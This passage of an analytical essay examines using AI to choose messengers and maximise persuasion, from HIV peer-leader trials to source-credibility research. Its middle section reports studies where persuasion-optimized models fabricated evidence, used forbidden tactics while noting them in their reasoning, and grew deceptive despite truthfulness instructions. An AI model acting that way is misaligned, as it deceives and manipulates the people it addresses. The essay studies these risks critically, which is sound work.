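The most complete field test of this kind of software took place among young people experiencing homelessness in Los Angeles, whose HIV rates are up to ten times those of young people with stable housing. Prevention programs often train a few "peer leaders", usually the most popular young people, to talk to their friends about testing and condoms. Some of these programs have failed, and researchers suspected that they had chosen the wrong leaders.

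*Pilot Testing an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm That Selects Homeless Youth Peer Leaders* (Rice, Petering and colleagues, 2016) describes a pilot that began with 62 young people at one center. An algorithm selected 24 of them as peer leaders, and 11 took part. Over three months, the share of young people who had taken a recent HIV test rose from 58% to 76%, while condom use did not change. There was no comparison group, so the surveys themselves could have caused the rise. *Artificial Intelligence for Low-Resource Communities* (Yadav, 2018) reports that the algorithms improved on the existing method by about 160% across three pilots meant to spread awareness of HIV.

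CHANGE, the system that went to a full trial, had to work without information that the textbook version assumes is available. Nobody had a map of the network, and the young people's Facebook friends turned out to be a poor guide to whom they talked to, so staff interviewed about a fifth of the participants about their contacts. They picked half of these at random and then interviewed a randomly chosen friend of each, because people named as friends tend to have more friends than average. The value of *p* was also unknown, so CHANGE looked for a group that would do nearly as well as possible at every value of *p*, as Ana and Cal do. It also assumed that only half of those invited would turn up, and it planned again after each training session.

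The trial enrolled 713 people aged 16 to 24 at three drop-in centers between 2016 and 2018. Each center hosted three separate groups, at least six months apart so that most clients would be new. CHANGE chose the peer leaders in one group, staff trained the most popular people in another, and the third had no peer leaders. Wilder and colleagues report that about 15% were trained, while Rice, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2020) report 20% in *Preliminary Results from a Peer-Led, Social Network Intervention, Augmented by Artificial Intelligence*. Leaders received the same training however they were chosen. It took about four hours, in groups of four or five, and covered sexual health, HIV prevention, communication, leadership and self-care. Seven weeks of half-hour check-ins followed. Leaders earned $60 for the training and $20 for each check-in.

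The clearest result was for anal sex without a condom in the past month. The percentages below are raw figures from Rice and colleagues. The odds ratios compare each group with the one that had no peer leaders, adjusted for demographics and differences at the start. A ratio below 1 means lower odds of the behavior.

| Peer leaders | Start | One month | Three months | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
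| Chosen by CHANGE | 27% | 18% | 18% | 0.69 (0.49–0.98) |
| Most popular | 33% | 35% | 24% | 0.80 (0.55–1.17) |
| None | 22% | 21% | 24% | – |

Only CHANGE produced a statistically significant improvement over having no peer leaders, as Wilder and colleagues conclude, but this doesn't establish that CHANGE beat popularity. The two intervals overlap almost entirely, and in the raw figures both groups finished nine percentage points below where they started. (The abstract of the report by Rice and colleagues gives somewhat different percentages, with a fall of ten points under CHANGE and nine under popularity.) The difference in timing is more striking. The CHANGE group had improved within a month and the popularity group only by the third month, which matters when many clients leave before then.

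Effects on other outcomes were weaker. For vaginal sex without a condom, the odds ratios were 0.78 with CHANGE and 0.88 with popular leaders, and both intervals included 1. HIV testing rose in all three groups, and neither set of peer leaders had a detectable effect on it. Knowledge about HIV rose mainly among the peer leaders. The reduction in condomless anal sex remained after the analysts accounted for the leaders' own behavior, so the intervention seems to have influenced people other than the leaders.

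Of the participants, 34% missed the one-month survey, 42% missed the three-month survey, and 25% missed both. Wilder and colleagues found no link between dropping out and risky behavior at the start, but Rice and colleagues found that those who missed both surveys had known less about HIV and were more likely to be in the popularity group. All the behavior is self-reported, and the first popularity group answered a differently worded question about condoms. Although the study included 713 people, researchers assigned whole groups to each method instead of randomizing individuals. Each method had only three groups, so an unusual season at one center could account for much of the results.

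The trial offers only fairly narrow reassurance about using AI to select messengers. CHANGE was set to maximize the expected number of young people who would receive information about HIV prevention. It had no data on who found whom hard to refuse, and its objective did not require any. Social workers, not the software, designed the training and the message. Young people became more willing to name their friends after staff told them that a computer program would use the names to pick peer leaders.

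It is also unclear how much choosing messengers cleverly helps. Wilder and colleagues review earlier studies in which leaders nominated by their own communities only sometimes spread messages better than randomly chosen ones. In some theoretical networks, recruiting a few more people at random works better than mapping who knows whom.

### Passing on HIV tests in China

A Chinese project shifted the objective from getting people to hear a message toward getting them to act on it. Gay and bisexual men ordered HIV self-test kits and passed them to friends and partners. In *Identification of Key Influencers for Secondary Distribution of HIV Self-Testing Kits*, Jing, Ye and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict who would do this well, using data on 309 men from an earlier trial and three definitions of a key influencer. Sixty men met the first definition by passing kits to at least two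 people, 73 met the second by reaching someone who had never tested before, and 23 met the third by reaching someone with undiagnosed HIV. A program to find undiagnosed infections would therefore train its model to identify different men than a program to hand out kits.

Ni, Lu and colleagues then tried machine learning in the field in *A Machine Learning Model for Identifying Sexual Health Influencers* (2024). They recruited 1,828 men through BlueD, China's largest gay social networking app, and divided them at random into two halves. A model picked 465 messengers from one half, and the researchers picked 465 from the other using a six-question scale on which men rated their own influence. Only about a quarter of those picked ordered test kits, 113 from the model's list and 116 from the scale's. Men from the model's list got an average of 1.76 other people to test, compared with 0.88 for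 men from the scale's list.

The model doubled the number of people tested per messenger. The averages for first-time testers were 0.73 and 0.38, a gap that could be due to chance. Each group's contacts included four people with a reactive result, which needs a confirmatory test. Four is far too few to conclude much from, but the results don't suggest that twice as many tests found twice as many new infections. Ni and colleagues think the variables they gave the model mainly favored the total number of people tested. Those variables included how many kits a man wanted and whether he intended to pass them on, so the model may have selected men more for their eagerness than for how much others trusted them.

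The men consented online and knew they would earn $3 for each contact who uploaded a valid result. Ni and colleagues don't say whether anyone told them how the model had picked them. Because most of the men picked never ordered a kit, the initial random split doesn't guarantee that the two groups of active messengers were alike.

*Can online peer influencers accelerate HIV testing among young adult males* (Wafula, Amukoye and Ngure, 2026) describes a planned trial that will use network analysis to pick 15 influencers for WhatsApp groups in Nairobi, with verified HIV tests as the outcome. The comparison groups will have no influencers, so the trial can show whether influencers increase testing, but not whether network analysis picks better influencers than other methods.

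In all of these projects, people controlled the message, and the software never searched for the speaker an audience would find hardest to refuse. The projects are good evidence that an algorithm can help choose messengers without anything sinister happening, but they can't show that choosing messengers to maximize acceptance is safe, because none of them did this.

### What persuasion training does to accuracy

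The closest evidence comes from language models that researchers tuned to persuade people directly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. One of their methods closely resembles how the clinic agent chose between the letter, the nurse and the pastor, except that it selected replies instead of speakers. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

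On open-source models, this selection raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Other ways of raising persuasion reduced accuracy more. The most persuasive instruction the researchers tried was to argue with facts and evidence. When they gave it to a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of the model's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and that 29.7% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

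The models seem to have persuaded people by making many claims, and they became less accurate as they made more. The evidence suggests that the false claims themselves did not make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate and it persuaded people no better. This is a concern for anyone setting an objective, because accuracy fell even though the falsehoods did not help the sender.

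Rewarding a model directly for changing minds can do more damage. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of London criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor, who was supposed to use only the evidence on record, and another model played a juror. The only substantive reward was the change in the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. With a stubborn juror, the prosecutor invented about one piece of evidence per case at the start of training and more than six after 100 rounds.

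Wei and colleagues also tried to prevent this. Telling the model which tactics were forbidden helped at first, but the effect wore off during training, and the model sometimes listed the forbidden tactics in its written reasoning just before using them. Training it to recognize fabrications made it very good at doing so but barely changed how often it produced them. Subtracting points for each forbidden tactic worked better, cutting their use by more than half, but left the model less persuasive than it would have been otherwise. In this setup, unlike in the British experiments, inventing evidence was associated with larger changes in belief. However, the juror was software and may have been easier to fool than a person.

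The same pattern appears in simulated sales and elections, which are closer to ordinary messenger work. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found that a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even when they told the models to stay truthful.

Listeners can only partly be relied on to sort true from false. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) pooled four experiments and found that AI assistants won over people who disagreed with them 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% of the time when arguing against it. Most of that gap came from the first question, and it had nearly closed by the last.

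Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI arguing against a conspiracy theory did not reliably shift average belief more than AI arguing for it. With its safeguards removed, an AI raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when told to argue for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when told to argue against it. Telling a standard model to use only accurate arguments cut the increase from 11.9 points to 4.6 and left its debunking about as effective as before. Much of the misleading that remained came from true statements selected and arranged to suggest something false. A script written for a trusted messenger, such as a pastor, could mislead in the same way and still pass every fact-check.

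Costello and colleagues asked people to draft a social media post after talking with an AI and say whether they would share it. The share willing to post against the conspiracy rose by 22 percentage points after an AI argued against it, but the share willing to post in its favor rose by less than 9 points after any of the tested models argued for it. People appear to be choosier about what they will say publicly than about what they will believe. This is encouraging for anyone who relies on human messengers, because a messenger who knows what the message is for can use that caution to protect the audience, though a fee might weaken it.

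None of these experiments involved choosing a speaker. But the prosecutor invented evidence because its reward depended on producing belief, not on how it did so. An agent that counts only bookings is in a similar position when it compares the nurse with the pastor.

### Counting informed bookings

Suppose the county surveys the parents who book and asks each to state the main benefit and the main risk of the vaccine. In this invented example, 90% of those who booked after hearing the nurse can do it, and 50% of those who booked after hearing the pastor. With 3,000 parents:

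| | Nurse | Pastor |
|---|---|---|
| Share who book | 18% | 26% |
| Bookings | 540 | 780 |
| Share of those who can state benefit and risk | 90% | 50% |
| Informed bookings | 486 | 390 |

The pastor leads by 240 on bookings, and the nurse leads by 96 on informed bookings. The letter can't lead on either measure, because it produces only 300 bookings in total. Everything else is the same, including the agent's skill at prediction, so the county effectively chose between the nurse and the pastor when it set the objective.

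One objection is that a vaccine protects a child whether or not the parent understands the leaflet. If the county sends the nurse, it will get fewer bookings, and some of the children who go unvaccinated as a result may catch measles. Insisting on informed bookings can therefore seem like putting other people's children at risk for something inessential.

The reply is strong. If an informed booking counts as 1 and an uninformed booking as *v*, the pastor scores 390 + 390*v* and the nurse 486 + 54*v*, so the nurse comes out ahead only if *v* is below about 0.29. To prefer the nurse's results, someone would have to think that a vaccinated child is worth less than a third as much when the parent can't explain the vaccine. Most people who care about measles would not accept that, so on these numbers they should prefer the pastor's results, whatever they think of the method.

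But *v* depends on the decision. For a vote, a loan or a place in a risky drug trial, a yes from someone who can't say what they agreed to may be worth very little or even be a harm. The reply also assumes that the sender is right about the product. In the vitamin version of the case, the uninformed bookings are the ones most likely to be mistakes, and an agent told to maximize bookings would seek them as much as any others. A county that is sure about measles can defend a high *v* for measles, but it shouldn't automatically reuse that value for its next campaign.

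Informed bookings are also an imperfect objective. An agent could raise the score by coaching parents to repeat two sentences they barely understand. The measure also gives no credit when a parent understands the vaccine and decides against it, so the agent still has an incentive to push for a yes. Counting informed refusals as well as informed bookings would remove that incentive, but the objective would no longer favor vaccination, and a health department might reasonably reject it.

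The county might also get many bookings and have most of the parents understand the benefit and the risk. It could send the pastor and have clinic staff explain both before each injection. If nine in ten of the parents who hadn't understood then did, the pastor's informed bookings would rise from 390 to 741, compared with 535 for the nurse with the same help. Parents who had already told their pastor yes might find it awkward to back out at that point, but they could do so without the pastor watching.

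## How much the messenger changes minds

The clinic agent picked the pastor because it expected 26% of parents to book after hearing the pastor and 10% after a plain letter. Those estimates could be badly wrong. Psychologists have spent 75 years measuring how much difference a speaker makes, mostly by attributing the same message to different people, and have found anything from a large difference to none. The effect depends heavily on source credibility, which is how expert and trustworthy the audience thinks the speaker is. It also depends on whom the trusted speaker is compared with and how long researchers wait before asking people their views.

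### The same words under different names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four short articles on disputed questions of the day, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Each booklet attributed two articles to sources that most students trusted and two to sources that most distrusted. The submarine article was attributed to either Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, or *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In a survey five days earlier, which the students had no reason to connect with the articles, 94% had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

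Sixty-one students attended all three sessions, which gave 122 readings under trusted names and 122 under distrusted ones. The researchers calculated net change as the share of readings after which a student's opinion had moved toward the article, minus the share after which it had moved away. Net change was 23.0% for trusted names and 6.6% for distrusted names, but the gap varied widely by subject. On submarines, net change was 36% for trusted names and zero for distrusted ones. On the future of movie theaters, it was slightly higher for a gossip columnist (16.7%) than for *Fortune* magazine (12.9%).

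The students learned about as much from the sources they distrusted, answering 82% of factual questions correctly, compared with 84% for the trusted sources. They evidently remembered what *Pravda* said without believing it. In the invented figures for informed bookings, the pastor's listeners understood the vaccine less well than the nurse's did. If the Yale students are any guide, a gap like that would come from what the two speakers explained rather than from who they were.

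The experiment is a poor guide to the size of the pastor's advantage, though, because it compared trusted sources with distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss had no neutral source, and they thought the difference came mainly from students rejecting the distrusted sources. Most parents trust both nurses and pastors, so an agent choosing between the two can't expect to gain as much as it would by replacing *Pravda* with Oppenheimer.

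*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004), a review of five decades of experiments, found that highly credible sources generally persuade better than less credible ones, but that high credibility can make a source less persuasive under some conditions. One explanation psychologists have offered is that people who already agree with a message may leave an expert to make the case, but come up with their own arguments when the speaker seems weak, and end up more convinced. A county might therefore gain little by sending its most impressive doctor to parents who already plan to book an appointment.

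The audience's prior opinions also affect how much the messenger matters. Theories of persuasion predict that people rely more on the speaker when they are unable or unwilling to think the message through. *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) tested this by combining 54 data sets from experiments that measured opinions at least twice after a message. The pattern appeared only among people who had no opinion on the topic beforehand and could not form one from the message. Topics on which people had no prior opinion included a fictitious product advertised in a commercial and a made-up political issue in a foreign country.

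Most parents have some view of measles vaccines before the pastor speaks. The pastor's credibility can still matter, since the Yale students also had opinions and shifted them. But parents' existing views suggest that a sender gains most from a trusted messenger when the audience knows nothing about what the sender is promoting. The vitamin seller may therefore have more to gain from the pastor than the county does.

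### Whether the difference lasts

When Hovland and Weiss questioned the same students four weeks later, the gap between trusted and distrusted sources had closed. The net change in opinion had fallen from 23.0% to about 12% for trusted sources and risen from 6.6% to 14% for distrusted ones. More students now agreed with distrusted sources such as *Pravda*, even though they had read nothing further from them.

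Hovland had seen something similar in soldiers who watched an army propaganda film, and he and his colleagues had named it the sleeper effect. The 1951 explanation is that readers forget the arguments at the same rate whoever made them, but their reason for rejecting the arguments stops influencing them sooner. This can happen even if they remember the source. Among students who had disagreed with an article from a distrusted source, 55% could still name that source after four weeks. They had probably stopped thinking of it when the subject came up.

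Psychologists then argued for decades about whether the effect exists. Nobody was surprised that the gap could close simply because the trusted speaker's influence fades. The stronger claim is that a distrusted speaker's message becomes more persuasive over time, and so many attempts to reproduce this failed that some researchers proposed abandoning the idea in the 1970s. Defenders replied that the failed experiments hadn't tested it properly, because the message has to be convincing enough to work without its source, and the source has to be bad enough to suppress the message's influence at first. A later series of 17 experiments found the effect mostly when readers learned about the bad source after the message instead of before it.

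Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available results and largely sided with defenders of the sleeper effect. People became more persuaded over time when both the arguments and the reason to discount them made a strong first impression. The increase was larger among people who were able and motivated to think about the message, and when the discrediting information came last. The effect seems real but needs particular conditions. Albarracín and colleagues (2017) argue that the usual account is incomplete, because a weak message from a credible speaker can also gain influence later.

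How much this matters to a sender depends on when the sender needs people to act. If the pastor's advantage lasts two weeks and parents book on Monday, the county gets nearly all of it. A campaign that sends the pastor out in August to win votes in November might get very little. Hovland and Weiss also expected the sleeper effect to disappear when people can't think of the subject without thinking of the speaker. Parents who see the pastor every Sunday are reminded each week who told them to book, so the pastor's advantage may last longer with them.

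### Trusted people outside the laboratory

Public-health workers commonly advise using "trusted messengers", and much of the support for this comes from surveys. Nan's research review *Vaccine communication* (2026) reports that healthcare providers are among the most trusted sources and that clear recommendations from them raise uptake. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people who trusted scientists and health professionals were more likely to accept a vaccine, while people who relied on social media influencers or politically motivated figures were more hesitant. But people choose whom to listen to. Someone who already dislikes vaccines may seek out an influencer who agrees, and the survey results would look the same as if the influencer had persuaded them.

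Trials that assign the messenger at random avoid this problem. In *Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (2019), Alsan, Garrick and Graziani assigned Black men in Oakland, California, to either a Black or a non-Black male doctor. The men chose which preventive services they wanted after seeing only a photograph of the doctor, then chose again after meeting him. At first the two groups picked a similar number of services. After the meeting, the men with a Black doctor were much more likely to choose each service offered, particularly the invasive ones.

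The doctor's race made a difference only after the men had talked with the doctor. If race had worked as a simple label, the photograph should have been enough. The doctors were free to talk as they liked, so the two groups of men may have heard quite different things. The trial gives good reason to think that who the doctor is can change what patients accept, but it doesn't show that a Black doctor reading out a fixed script would have had the same effect.

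People can also be persuaded more by someone like them than by an expert. Alsan and Eichmeyer (2024), in *Experimental Evidence on the Effectiveness of Nonexperts for Improving Vaccine Demand*, varied both the speaker and the message for Black and White men in the United States without a college education. Laypeople of the same race as the viewer were the most effective at promoting vaccination, especially among the men least willing to get vaccinated. An agent that maximizes acceptance in a group like this would learn to choose laypeople over doctors, even though doctors know more about vaccines. This isn't necessarily harmful, since laypeople can repeat accurate advice, but they are less likely than doctors to notice when advice is wrong.

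Some messengers succeed mainly because they reach many people. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2019), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, asked people in Indian villages who was good at spreading news, and then gave those people information about immunization camps. In these villages, 22% more children received vaccines each month than in villages where the researchers informed randomly chosen people. Villagers nominated people for their skill at spreading news rather than for their wisdom or honesty, so much of the gain may have come from more parents hearing about the camps. The vaccination figures alone can't separate the effect of trust in the messenger from the effect of reaching more people.

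The largest of these trials ran in October 2021, when Larsen, Ryan and colleagues showed millions of YouTube users a 27-second advertisement built around Donald Trump's endorsement of the COVID-19 vaccine. They report in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023) that the advertisement led to about 103 additional vaccinations in the average targeted county, or roughly 104,000 across 1,014 counties. The campaign cost about $100,000, or about a dollar per additional vaccination.

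This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the surveys, which link listening to political figures with hesitancy. It fits better with Nan's point that credible experts may persuade very little once attitudes to vaccines become part of a political identity, because then a politician from the audience's own side may be the only credible speaker left. However, the comparison counties got no advertisement from the campaign, rather than the same advertisement with a doctor in it, so the result can't separate Trump's effect from the effects of the words, the editing and the reminder that vaccines were available.

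### Human labels and AI labels

Experiments that vary only the stated source of a message give little evidence that people discount it because it comes from a machine. Boissin, Costello and Alonso (2025) had 955 people talk to a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory or some other poorly supported belief they held. They told some participants that the chatbot was an AI tool and others that it was a human expert, and also varied whether it chatted like a person. Confidence in the beliefs fell in every group, with no significant differences between groups.

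A different set of experiments found an advantage for the AI label. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes how Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek gave people a message against their own position on a policy, such as a case against vaccination for someone who favored vaccines. Everyone read the same text, but some were told that people had written it and others that an AI had. Those who thought it came from an AI were more open to the opposing view, more willing to share the arguments and look for more of them, and felt less animosity toward the other side. Tormala's explanation is that people expect a human opponent to be biased and out to win, but see an AI as well informed and not trying to persuade them.

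A reader can be open to an argument and still reject it. If Tormala is right about the reason, the AI label's advantage depends on readers believing that an AI isn't trying to persuade them. That belief is sometimes false, as it is for the clinic agent. A sender could exploit the AI label just as it could exploit people's trust in the pastor.

People also form their own ideas about who is talking, whatever the label says. In the last experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants discussed quiz questions with "an advisor" who might be a person or an AI. Of those who had the AI, 94% guessed correctly, perhaps because it wrote messages about four times as long. Of those who had a person, 53% thought it was an AI. This second group is informative because everyone in it had a human advisor, and the advisors did about equally well whether participants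 took them for a human or a machine, persuading 51% and 47% on the final question. (Participants weren't assigned to these guesses at random, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

The same experiment suggests that an advisor's track record can matter more for an AI than for a person. Participants learned the correct answer after each question. On the last question, an AI that had been right on all four earlier questions persuaded 90% of participants, while an AI that had been right on two of the four persuaded 55%. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It is unclear why people gave the human advisors so little credit for being right.

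An average effect can hide opposite reactions. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, draw on transcripts from an earlier experiment in which a chatbot argued with people about conspiracy theories. Some of those who resisted treated the chatbot as a gullible person. One told it that it saw "everything as sunshine and rainbows", and another that it believed whatever it read. Others may defer to a chatbot because they imagine it has read everything. Wardle and colleagues complain that researchers seldom ask participants beforehand what they think an AI is. Without that information, a finding of no difference between labels could mean that nobody cares about the label, or that it attracts as many people as it repels.

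*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested whether people would follow an AI over human experts who disagreed with it. In the study, 407 people in the UK read about a fictional city that was planning flood barriers. They also read an assessment by experts, who recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, and decided whether to approve the budget. They then questioned an AI assistant that had instructions to argue that the experts were exaggerating. Afterward, between 54% and 60% of those in each group who had first approved the budget rejected it, while 9.5% of those who had first rejected it changed to approving it.

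Yazan and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert. The design doesn't really support such a general claim. The experts always spoke first and couldn't reply, while the assistant answered questions and ended its answers by encouraging people to reconsider. No group heard the same objections from a second human expert, who might have been just as persuasive. The city was also imaginary, and participants lost nothing by changing sides.

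The comparison between versions of the assistant is sounder, because each participant got a version at random. Yazan and colleagues made some assistants warm, with praise and emojis, and had some explain things in terms of the participant's job or hobbies. Each change alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. An assistant with both did about as well as the plain one. Neither change detectably affected the decision about the budget. Warmth did not help in this study, though the messenger was a machine and the subject was a flood-barrier budget for a fictional city. It would be rash to assume that a pastor's warmth always helps.

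### When a human voice adds something

In the labeling experiments, the "human expert" was only a name for a chatbot, so participants had no relationship with the expert and did not expect one. These experiments are good evidence that the word "human" adds little to a strong argument, but almost no evidence about the effect of a messenger people already know, such as their pastor. A human messenger does seem to have mattered in the trials in Oakland and on YouTube, where the audience could meet the messenger or had known them for years.

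A person can also draw on experiences that an AI can't honestly claim. In a study Walsh also describes, Robb Willer and colleagues compared political messages written by people with messages written by AI, without telling readers which was which. The messages were about equally persuasive, but readers said the human ones persuaded through stories and personal experience, and the AI ones through clear facts and logic. A pastor who remembers a child in the congregation who went deaf after measles can tell parents a story that is both moving and true. If the agent writes that memory into the script for a pastor who has no such memory, the story is false, and hearing it from a pastor makes it easier to believe.

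A trusted messenger probably adds least when the audience already has the facts, trusts the sender and can check the claim. A parent who gets reliable letters from the clinic, for example, may need only the Saturday opening hours. The messenger probably adds most when people would otherwise ignore or reject the sender. Those people also have the strongest interest in knowing who the sender is, because the messenger gets them to listen to a message they would have rejected from the sender.

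### A companion who agrees

A messenger can sometimes persuade people just by being seen to agree, and an AI can play this part itself. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, recruited 480 people in Japan, 120 for each of four groups, for a text chat about eating regular or balanced meals. One group talked only with an AI persuader. In the other three, a second AI agent named Yuu joined as a fellow listener and started out doubtful. Yuu came around on the third of five turns in two of these groups and stayed doubtful in the other. Two groups, one where Yuu agreed and the one where it didn't, first had a friendly chat with Yuu about exercise, sleep or cleaning.

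After a friendly chat, people changed their attitudes more if their companion, Yuu, agreed with the persuader than if it held out, by 0.625 points on a five-point scale. Participants' ratings of their own acceptance also jumped at the turn when Yuu gave in. The evidence that an agreeable companion persuades people more than no companion is much weaker. People who talked only with the persuader also changed more than those who watched Yuu hold out, by 0.358 points, so an agreeable Yuu beat no Yuu by only about 0.27 points, which was not a significant difference. Without the friendly chat, people with an agreeable Yuu changed about 0.16 points less than those with no Yuu, though this too could be chance.

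The clearest lesson is that a visible doubter slows persuasion. A sender who chooses who else is present when people hear a message might gain more by keeping skeptics out than by adding supporters. The details are less certain. Before the chat, participants practiced judging whether an agent had been persuaded, which may have made them watch Yuu more closely. The attitude questions also changed from how people usually ate to how they would like to eat, so some of the apparent change in every group may just be the difference between habits and intentions.

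### Separating the messenger from the message

In the clinic case, the agent compares a plain letter with a pastor who delivers a script. Two things differ between them, the speaker and the words, and the 16-point gap can't be credited to either one. To separate them, the county needs to try both texts with both messengers. Suppose it gets these invented results:

| Share who book | Plain text | Agent's script |
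|---|---|---|
| Letter | 10% | 14% |
| Pastor | 21% | 26% |

With the plain text, the pastor adds 11 points to the letter. With the script, the pastor adds 12. The average is the messenger's effect:

½ × [(21 − 10) + (26 − 14)] = 11.5 points

The script adds 4 points to the letter and 5 points to the pastor, so its average effect is:

½ × [(14 − 10) + (26 − 21)] = 4.5 points

Calculated this way, the two averages always add up to the full gap, which here is 16 points. Among 3,000 parents, the pastor with the script would bring in 480 more bookings than the plain letter, about 345 from the pastor and 135 from the script. Someone who compared only these two conditions and attributed the whole difference to the pastor would overstate the pastor's effect by more than a third.

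The same mistake can affect the choice between the pastor and the nurse. The agent predicted 26% for the pastor and 18% for the nurse. If the nurse's figure assumes the plain text, it should be compared with the pastor's 21% for the same text, which reduces the pastor's lead from 8 points to 3. The agent may have chosen the pastor partly because it wrote a better message for the pastor.

To measure these effects, the county could divide its 3,000 parents at random into four groups of 750. Each average would then have a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way, so the county could be confident that both the pastor and the script had some effect. The difference between 11 and 12 indicates whether the script works better when the pastor delivers it, but its margin would be about 5.4 points, far too wide to detect a difference of 1 point. These margins also assume that parents respond independently.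 If they all hear the pastor in the same room and discuss it afterward, the results describe one congregation on one Sunday, and the county would need to repeat the trial in many churches to get comparable precision.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure several effects of the messenger together. A letter is private and easy to throw away, while people at a service will usually hear a sermon through, so anyone who stood up and spoke would produce some of the 11.5 points. The county could find out how much by having a stranger read the script at similar services. Any further effect from the pastor would come from the pastor's standing with the parents, which includes both their confidence in the pastor's judgment and their reluctance to disappoint someone they will see next week.

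The split is tidy in the clinic example because the script helps about equally in both cases. Real results can be messier. One experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* happens to have the same two-by-two form. Students discussed four questions with an AI assistant that was right every time or wrong every time, and learned the correct answer after each. Then the assistant told them that they were wrong about a question they had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. For some students the assistant gave only its answer, and for others it argued the point in conversation. The share who switched to the wrong answer was:

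| | Answer only | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant had been wrong | 6% | 21% |
| Assistant had been right | 25% | 67% |

A good record raised the share of people who switched by 19 points when the assistant only stated an answer and by 46 points when it could argue, so the average of 32.5 describes neither case. It multiplied the odds of switching (the number of people who switch for each person who doesn't) about fivefold when the assistant only stated an answer and between seven- and eightfold when it could argue, but those two ratios did not differ reliably. Whether trust and argument reinforce each other therefore depends partly on whether the effect is measured in points or in odds.

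A sender who counts bookings cares about percentage points, because each point represents a number of people. A trusted messenger can raise bookings by more than twice as many points with a good argument as without one. An AI that writes the script and picks the speaker controls both, and testing either one alone could badly underestimate their combined effect.

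## Whether the messenger's trust bears on the claim

In the invented trial of letters and scripts, the pastor raised bookings by about 11.5 points. That gain doesn't establish that anyone manipulated the parents, because trusting a speaker can be reasonable. It matters whether the parents' reasons for trusting the pastor have anything to do with measles.

### What the parents are relying on

A pastor who used to be a pediatric nurse can judge whether a vaccine is safe. A pastor with no medical training may still know which families work on Saturdays, have no car or are afraid of getting a bill. That knowledge makes the pastor worth hearing on whether a vaccination clinic would suit a particular family, but not on side effects. Parents may also love the pastor or feel indebted, but those feelings aren't evidence that the vaccine works, because parents would feel the same way if it were useless.

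These grounds are easy to mix up because one talk can make several claims. Parents who know from experience that the pastor is right about opening hours and bills may, without noticing, trust the pastor just as much about side effects.

*Attitude change* (Wood, 2000) reviews a related distinction that psychologists have long drawn between informational influence, which is taking what other people say as evidence about reality, and normative influence, which is conforming to what they expect. A parent who books an appointment to avoid disappointing the pastor is responding to normative influence and has not learned anything about measles.

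The parents' affection for their pastor does have some bearing on whether to believe the message. A pastor who sat with a dying woman has shown good will toward her family and is probably less likely than a stranger to lie to them. But this is evidence of honesty, and an honest person can be wrong about vaccines. If the agent wrote the script and the pastor never checked it, the parents may have good reason to believe their pastor wouldn't deceive them, but that doesn't protect them from being deceived by the agent.

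### What listeners infer from a speaker's motives

Listeners also consider why a speaker is saying something. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) summarizes a 1978 experiment by Eagly, Wood and Chaiken that tested this. Participants read about a small town whose main employer had to choose between an expensive change to its waste disposal and a gradual one that might ruin the river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favor of protecting the river. The researchers varied whether he had past ties to industry or to environmental interests, and whether he spoke to company workers or to a crowd of environmentalists and tourism businesses.

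When the lawyer had environmental ties, participants suspected what the researchers called a knowledge bias: they thought he was sincere but had a slanted view of the facts. When he spoke to environmentalists, they suspected a reporting bias, in which he told the audience what it wanted to hear. Either suspicion made the speech less persuasive. It was more persuasive when it went against his background or his audience's views, because the most likely remaining explanation was that the facts supported him.

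In Wood's follow-up, 288 students read interviews with a fictional student, Jim H., whose views on free speech either fitted or clashed with his position on restricting pornography on campus. Students changed their opinions more when his position was unexpected, and they rated him less biased, though no more sincere. The effect on opinions was weak, and neither group differed reliably from students who knew nothing about Jim's background. Students who heard the unexpected position also remembered fewer of his arguments than those without background information. Wood's explanation is that they could pay less attention to what Jim said once they had a clear reason to think him unbiased.

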